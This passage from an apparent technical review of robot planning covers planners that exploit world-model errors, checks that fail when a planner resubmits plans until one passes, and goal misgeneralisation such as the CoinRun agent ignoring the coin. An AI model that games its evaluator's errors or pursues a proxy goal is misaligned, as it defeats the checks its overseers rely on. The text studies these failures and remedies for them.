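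A different type of network did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues built a strong Go program on a vision transformer, and an attacker beat it in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. KataGo has since moved to a transformer, according to AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, but Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason to expect that this change alone will protect it. KataGo remains extremely strong against people who play normally. Cheon (2026) reports in the South Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, became the first person to beat it in an official game in July 2026, with a two-stone head start.

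In the experiments with world models, the planner's own search found the model's errors, even though nobody was attacking the planner. A kitchen robot could have the same problem without an opponent trying to trick it.

### The price of staying near known data

Keeping the search near recorded behaviour also excludes good plans that nobody recorded. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a robot's recorded sequences takes the bowl to the stove, and the planner starts its search from 100 sequences chosen at random. The chance that any of them goes to the stove is only about 10%. The restriction protects the planner from errors by tying it to its training data, which also gave the policy its bias towards the plate.

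Caselli and colleagues' results show some signs of this drawback. In a second task, where a robot moves a cube, restricting the search lowered success at 75 steps from 58.7% to 42.7% when the planner looked two macro-actions ahead. The restriction did no harm when the planner looked only one ahead (66.7% without it and 69.3% with it). In the block-pushing task, they also limited the planner to a fixed vocabulary of macro-actions. At 75 steps, a vocabulary of 128 raised success from 20% to 34%, but one of 16 left it at 20%, apparently because it was too small to express the plans the robot needed.

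In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, Xiang and Liu (2026) replaced the high-level search with a small network, trained on recordings, that guides the world model towards the next subgoal. Success rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three of four simulated tasks and stayed at 48.7% on the fourth, block pushing. Since the world model was the same, this is strong evidence that the search was doing harm. But the new network is itself a learned policy. If nearly all its recordings ended at the plate, it could develop the same drive that the planner is supposed to overrule.

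Restricting the parts of a plan to what the model saw in training may hurt performance less than restricting the whole plan. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* tested planners in maze layouts absent from training. On the longest routes, the hierarchical planner succeeded in 83% of trials, compared with 44% for the planner without a hierarchy and 48% for the best learned policy. Its macro-actions stayed within the range seen in training, but it could combine them into new routes. Combining parts in new ways does not always help, however. Caselli and colleagues got their best staged results when they started from whole recorded sequences instead of mixing parts of different ones.

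*CriticJEPA* (2026) offers another compromise. The world model mainly evaluates plans from a separate source, and the optimiser makes only short corrections to them. The paper reports better control with existing H-JEPA models, without changing their predictions.

### Penalising uncertainty

Engineers can also leave unfamiliar plans available but make them score worse. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a common way to detect them. A single network tends to be overconfident outside its training data, so engineers train several and treat disagreement between their predictions as a sign that the model is extrapolating. A simple version of the planner's score is then

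score = average prediction − β · disagreement.

In the earlier example, suppose the disagreement is 0.5 for familiar plans and 2 for unfamiliar ones, and β is 1. With 100 plans of each kind, the penalty lowers the best familiar score from 1.3 to 0.8 and the best unfamiliar score from 2.0 to 0.0, so the planner goes back to the familiar plan. With 1,000 of each, the best scores after the penalty are 1.1 for familiar plans and 1.5 for unfamiliar ones, so the planner chooses the unfamiliar plan again. To prevent this, β would have to be above about 1.24. A penalty that works for a short search can therefore fail when a faster computer lets the planner search more plans.

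A penalty on disagreement between networks is more flexible than a hard restriction, because a large enough predicted benefit can still justify an unfamiliar plan. Its main weakness is that it doesn't protect against errors the networks share. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, and even several separately developed Go programs misjudged the same rings of stones.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* found that scores computed from the world model's predictions did not separate bad plans from good ones. It proposes comparing the predictions with the planned actions. A small network estimates the total movement needed to produce the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't add up to that total. If the planned actions move the arm 10 centimetres but the model predicts that the bowl will travel 40, the plan gets a large penalty. In one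 test, this check raised the planner's result to 0.76 without retraining the world model, close to the 0.82 of a model retrained on corrected data.

The checking network is also learned, so a planner that optimises against it may eventually find its errors too. A safer design keeps at least one check out of the score and uses it only to accept or reject the finished plan. But even that check can fail if the planner keeps submitting plans until one passes. Suppose every plan is 1 unit worse than doing nothing, and the check estimates each plan's value with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1, then accepts any plan that appears better than doing nothing. A single plan passes about 16% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 82%. Engineers should therefore limit the number of attempts and have the robot stop or ask a person when none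 of the plans passes.

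## What happens when commands or conditions leave the policies' training range

A sound plan can still fail if it requires something outside the policy's training, or if the surroundings have changed since training. Suppose the kitchen robot's planner correctly sends the bowl to a stove that is higher than any in the demonstrations. The arm may hit the edge of the stove because it never learned to lift that high. Or it may skilfully set the bowl down on the worktop, because "put it on the surface at this height" fitted every demonstration as well as "put it on the stove" did. In both cases the planner may not detect the failure and go on to the next step as if the bowl were on the stove.

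Each failure needs a different remedy. An arm that can't lift high enough needs more training or an easier subgoal. An arm that pursues another goal needs something to stop it and then different training. A planner that misses the failure needs a better way to check results.

### Correct plans that the robot could not carry out

*LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues, 2026) tested a planner on a four-legged robot that sometimes has to clear its own path. The robot has two learned policies, one for walking to a given position and one for using its body to push an object to a given position. The planner is a small language model that receives the positions of the robot and the objects and writes a list of steps. Each step names a policy, a target position and, for pushing, an object. The robot carries out only the first step before the planner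 writes a new list.

In 45 trials on the real robot, the planner chose the right skills in the right order 44 times, but the robot completed the task only 34 times.

| Task | Right skills | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a goal | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Walk to an object, push it | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Push an obstacle away, walk to a goal | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Walk, push, walk | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
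| Push, walk, push (new to the planner) | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In the new task, the planner's walking targets caused the trouble. Some left the robot at a distance from the object that was outside the pushing policy's training range, and others left it facing the wrong way. The policy had learned to push mainly with the robot's left side, so it became unreliable when the object was on the right. Nobody had programmed this preference, and the planner had no information about it.

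Some departures from training did little harm. The pushing policy had trained with objects of up to 6 kilograms, but it pushed an 8-kilogram container to within about 10 centimetres of the target on average. The extra 2 kilograms mattered less than which side the object was on, so engineers can't tell from a list of training ranges which limits matter.

The new task was also outside the planner's own training. In a simplified simulation that tested only the planner, it solved 12 of 30 such tasks, while a classical planner with a rule written for this task solved 20. In six of its 18 failures, the learned planner used the steps of a familiar task, as a policy with a learned drive might. In the other 12, it chose the right steps but left the robot too far from the object to push it. The robot had to be within 1.2 metres, a limit that the training examples followed but did not include as an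 explicit rule.

The comparison gives the classical planner an advantage, because its designers knew what the new task would be. On the familiar task of pushing an obstacle away and then walking, the learned planner scored 109 out of 120 and the classical planner 86. The learned planner's weakness was choosing positions, but an ordinary program could check the 1.2-metre limit before the robot moves.

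### Training the planner and the policy on each other's output

*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (Grislain, Kappel and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem a coupling mismatch. The planner may propose subgoals that suit the task but the policy can't reach, and the policy may have trained on subgoals unlike the planner's. Both can happen even if the planner and the policy each work well alone.

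In their system, the planner generates images of how the scene should look at successive stages, and the policy moves the arm from one stage to the next. Their remedy, ORCHID, works as follows:

1. Engineers train the planner and the policy separately on human demonstrations.
2. The pair attempts many tasks, several times each if necessary, and the system keeps the first successful attempt at each.
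3. The planner trains on images of what the policy actually reached in those attempts, and the policy trains on the actions that worked.
4. The system adds these attempts to the earlier data, retrains both parts and repeats the process.

In CALVIN, a simulated test in which a robot arm receives five instructions in a row, the average number completed before a failure rose from 2.69 to 4.28 after three rounds. The share of runs that completed all five rose from 29% to 71%.

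To find out which part had to adapt, Grislain and colleagues retrained the planner, the policy or both on the same amount of data from the first round of successful attempts.

| Planner's training data | Policy's training data | Average completed | All five completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | Human demonstrations | 2.69 | 29.0% |
| Successful attempts | Human demonstrations | 2.45 | 24.4% |
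| Human demonstrations | Successful attempts | 2.86 | 33.4% |
| Successful attempts | Successful attempts | 2.89 | 34.7% |

Adapting only the planner made its subgoals easier to reach, but the robot completed fewer tasks. Grislain and colleagues suggest that an image leaves out details such as how to approach an object, and that the old policy had learned those details from human-style subgoals. A planner that sets only subgoals the policy can reach may therefore still get poor results.

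Most of the improvement in this comparison came from adapting the policy. The total gain was small, so much of the later rise to 4.28 probably came from more rounds and more data, not just from a better match between the parts.

ORCHID gives stronger evidence that the planner and policy work well together than that the planner controls the policy. The system keeps attempts that complete the task, whether or not the arm followed every subgoal. In the equal-data comparison, adapting both the planner and the policy brought the arm closer to the final subgoal but barely reduced its average distance across all subgoals. The adapted policy also became more dependent on the planner it was adapted with. When given subgoals from expert demonstrations, it succeeded 87.6% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the original policy. Engineers who later install a better planner may therefore have to retrain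 the policy too.

The method also needs some successes to learn from, so if the kitchen robot never gets the bowl onto the high stove, it has no successful attempt to copy. In a simpler test with only ten demonstrations per task, ten rounds raised success from 15.6% to 72.6%, but training stalled when the initial success rate was close to zero.

### How far a subgoal can be from training

Shi and Li (2026), in *Topological Necessities*, prove a limit on how badly a policy can miss its subgoals:

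average miss ≤ ε + L · W.

Here ε is the most the policy misses by, on average, when its subgoals resemble those in training. W is the average distance the training subgoals would have to move to match the planner's subgoals as a set. L is the most the miss can grow for each unit of that distance. The theorem therefore guarantees less accuracy the further the planner's subgoals are from those the policy practised.

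Suppose ε is 1 centimetre and L is 0.5. If the planner's subgoals are 10 centimetres from the training subgoals, the average miss is at most 6 centimetres. At a distance of 40 centimetres, the limit is 21 centimetres, which may be enough to miss the stove.

The policy can do much better than the limit, so an unfamiliar subgoal weakens the guarantee but doesn't mean the robot will fail. In practice, L is the main difficulty. Shi and Li assume that it is finite, but they acknowledge that errors can become arbitrarily large outside the training data. To find a realistic value for L, engineers would have to test the policy outside that data, and those tests would already show them how well it performs there.

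Shi and Li's experiments suggest that unfamiliarity is only part of the problem, because distant subgoals can be hard to use even after training. A simulated four-legged robot in a maze normally received nearby subgoals. When they gave it distant landmarks instead, success fell from 96.7% to 84.0% on one route and from 97.3% to 94.0% on another. They then trained a policy to head for such landmarks, but it still did 3.7 percentage points worse overall than the same kind of policy with nearby subgoals.

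### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

The best-known example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal, comes from the video game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that received a reward only when it collected a coin, and the coin was always at the end of the level. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts that when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway, still avoiding the obstacles competently.

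The reward was correct, so a better reward formula would not have prevented the failure. Hubinger and colleagues described a hypothetical agent that sought red things instead of doors, and CoinRun showed the same problem in a trained system. It is less clear that the CoinRun agent had a goal in Dolan and Dayan's sense. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes what it learned as a preference for a direction, which could be closer to a reflex. A planner whose goal was the coin would have the same trouble whether the agent had learned a goal or a reflex.

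*Institutional AI* also describes an agent that learned to visit spheres in the right order by following a red expert. When another guide visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it had access to signs of negative reward. A well-trained rat similarly keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants.

An agent's competence makes this failure harder to detect. A monitor for collisions or stalled movement would not flag the CoinRun agent, so the planner has to check whether the agent has the coin.

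Later research has looked for training methods that prevent the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) minimises the agent's worst regret, where regret is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. Suppose 10 of 1,000 training levels have the coin somewhere other than the end. An agent that always runs to the end collects 990 coins, so its average score is only 1% below perfect, and ordinary training may leave this behaviour uncorrected. But its regret in each of the other ten levels is 1, the worst possible, so training that minimises the worst regret has to correct the behaviour.

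The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In simulated grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were less prone to the problem than training on randomly varied levels, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the worst expected regret. The method still needs levels in which the two goals lead to different behaviour, because if the coin is at the end of every level, an agent that runs to the end has no regret.

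*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict from an agent's training history which goal it will pursue in unfamiliar situations. The researchers put agents in new environments with two objects and recorded which object each agent preferred. They note that the field still lacks a predictive understanding of how such preferences arise over several stages of training. Engineers therefore still have to test the finished policy, for instance by putting a plate and a stove in a new kitchen and seeing where the bowl goes.

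### Predicting whether a command will work

A planner can avoid some failures by rejecting subgoals that the policy is unlikely to achieve. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an estimator that does this. The estimator can reduce both incompetent behaviour and the pursuit of bad targets, but to evaluate a target, it needs information about what the agent can reach and how.

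Failed attempts are a useful source of that knowledge. In *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built VINE, a planner that learns from recordings of both successes and failures. It estimates the chance that a robot will reach its goal before entering an unrecoverable state, and drops subgoals for which that chance is low. They report better success rates across difficult manipulation tasks. But people controlled the robot remotely in these recordings, and what is hard for a person may not be hard for the policy. VINE also finishes its search before the robot moves, so its estimates don't account for later changes.

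In *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026) ask whether intervening will help at all. In their system, a language model gives π0.5 new instructions based on the scene as the robot works, and π0.5's weights stay unchanged. These instructions can help the robot recover, as when a person took a green cube out of the correct basket and the language model instructed the robot to put it back. In other cases, they make the robot do worse than it would with the user's original request.

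A learned test therefore looks at the starting scene and the request, and predicts how much steering will change the chance of success. The obvious rule is to steer whenever the prediction is zero or higher. The predictions can be wrong in unfamiliar scenes, so Jeong and colleagues set a stricter threshold:

1. They run the robot with and without steering in scenes that neither the language model nor the test has trained on.
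2. They select the cases in which steering reduced success, and rank them by the test's score.
3. They set the threshold so that at most 10% of new harmful cases should reach it.
4. If a new case scores below the threshold, π0.5 simply gets the original request.

The threshold therefore depends on the harmful cases. If there are m of them, it is the score at position (m + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, counting from the lowest. With 19 harmful cases, it is the 18th score. With fewer than nine, the position is higher than the number of scores, so the system never steers.

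| Setting | Threshold | Steers when steering does harm | Steers otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Zero | 38.9% | 70.2% |
| Simulation | Calibrated | 9.3% | 67.8% |
| Real robot | Zero | 61.1% | 100% |
| Real robot | Calibrated | 2.2% | 99.6% |

Calibration prevented most of the harmful steering and very little other steering, but it had a smaller effect on overall success. In simulation, the robot succeeded in 70.9% of runs when the system always steered, 75.0% with a threshold of zero and 76.0% with the calibrated threshold.

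The 10% limit is guaranteed only if the calibration cases and the new cases come from the same distribution. Jeong and colleagues calibrated with changes such as added objects, other camera angles and reworded requests, so the guarantee covers more changes of that sort but not a shift that nobody foresaw. Suppose the harmful cases' scores follow a bell curve, and a dirty camera lens raises all of them by one standard deviation. About 39% of the harmful cases would then pass a threshold meant to admit 10%. The system would have no warning, because their scores would look like ordinary good scores.

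Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies only to cases where steering would do harm. If steering would do harm in 90 of 100 new scenes, the system may steer in nine of those 90. At the simulated rate, it would also steer in about seven of the other ten, so more than half of its interventions would be harmful.

Leaving the policy alone also doesn't make it safe. This system falls back on π0.5 itself, with whatever drives it has, while Simplex falls back on a verified controller. The test is a good way to keep a planner from making things worse, but a robot that could hurt someone would also need a way to stop.

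### Failures that the planner misses

In one of the quadruped trials, the pushing policy stopped short of the required accuracy. The system called the planner only after a step was complete, so it never called it again, and the robot did not finish. A time limit on each step would have triggered another call to the planner. Jetti and colleagues recommend more frequent planning.

A planner can also miss a change in the surroundings. Shi and Li put a new wall in a simulated humanoid robot's maze. With the old subgoals, the robot succeeded in 7.3% of trials. They then removed the recorded routes that the wall blocked and computed new subgoals from the rest. Success rose to 92.0% with the same policy. Someone who saw only the failures might have retrained the policy unnecessarily. The researchers knew about the wall, but a robot in use would first have to discover it.

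A system can detect a failure and still not have enough time to fix it. In a simulated kitchen, Shi and Li undid a subtask that the robot had already finished. The system detected this immediately in all 50 trials, and the robot repeated the subtask. But because the time limit stayed the same, the robot completed the whole task in 4 trials, compared with 35 without the disturbance.

Some failures give little usable warning. In the largest maze, 71% of the four-legged robot's failures were sudden falls. Shi and Li compared 93 falls with 155 successful runs on seven measures of how the robot was walking. Most of the measures predicted falls no better than chance. The exceptions were speed and smoothness, which were both slightly higher before a fall, so stumbling would have been the wrong sign to monitor.

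### Which part has left its training data

Many of these failures look alike from outside, because the robot doesn't do what the user asked. To choose a remedy, engineers have to find out which part of the system is operating outside the conditions it was trained or designed for.

| Part outside its range | What fails | Example | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, after an unfamiliar command | The movement is inaccurate or incomplete | The quadruped has to push an object on its right | Train both levels together, or choose another subgoal |
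| Policy, when two goals that agreed in training separate | The robot skilfully does the wrong thing | The CoinRun agent leaves the coin behind | Train on cases that separate the goals, and check the outcome |
| Planner, in a new kind of task | The steps are familiar but wrong, or the targets are unusable | The quadruped stops too far from the object | Check known limits with ordinary software |
| Planner, after the surroundings change | The policy follows an outdated plan | A new wall blocks the route | Detect the change and compute new subgoals |
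| Test that decides whether to intervene | Harmful interventions pass | A dirty lens raises the scores | Recalibrate, and stop or ask a person if the cause is unknown |
| Shield | It acts too late | The floor is more slippery than its model assumes | Measure the braking again, or slow down |
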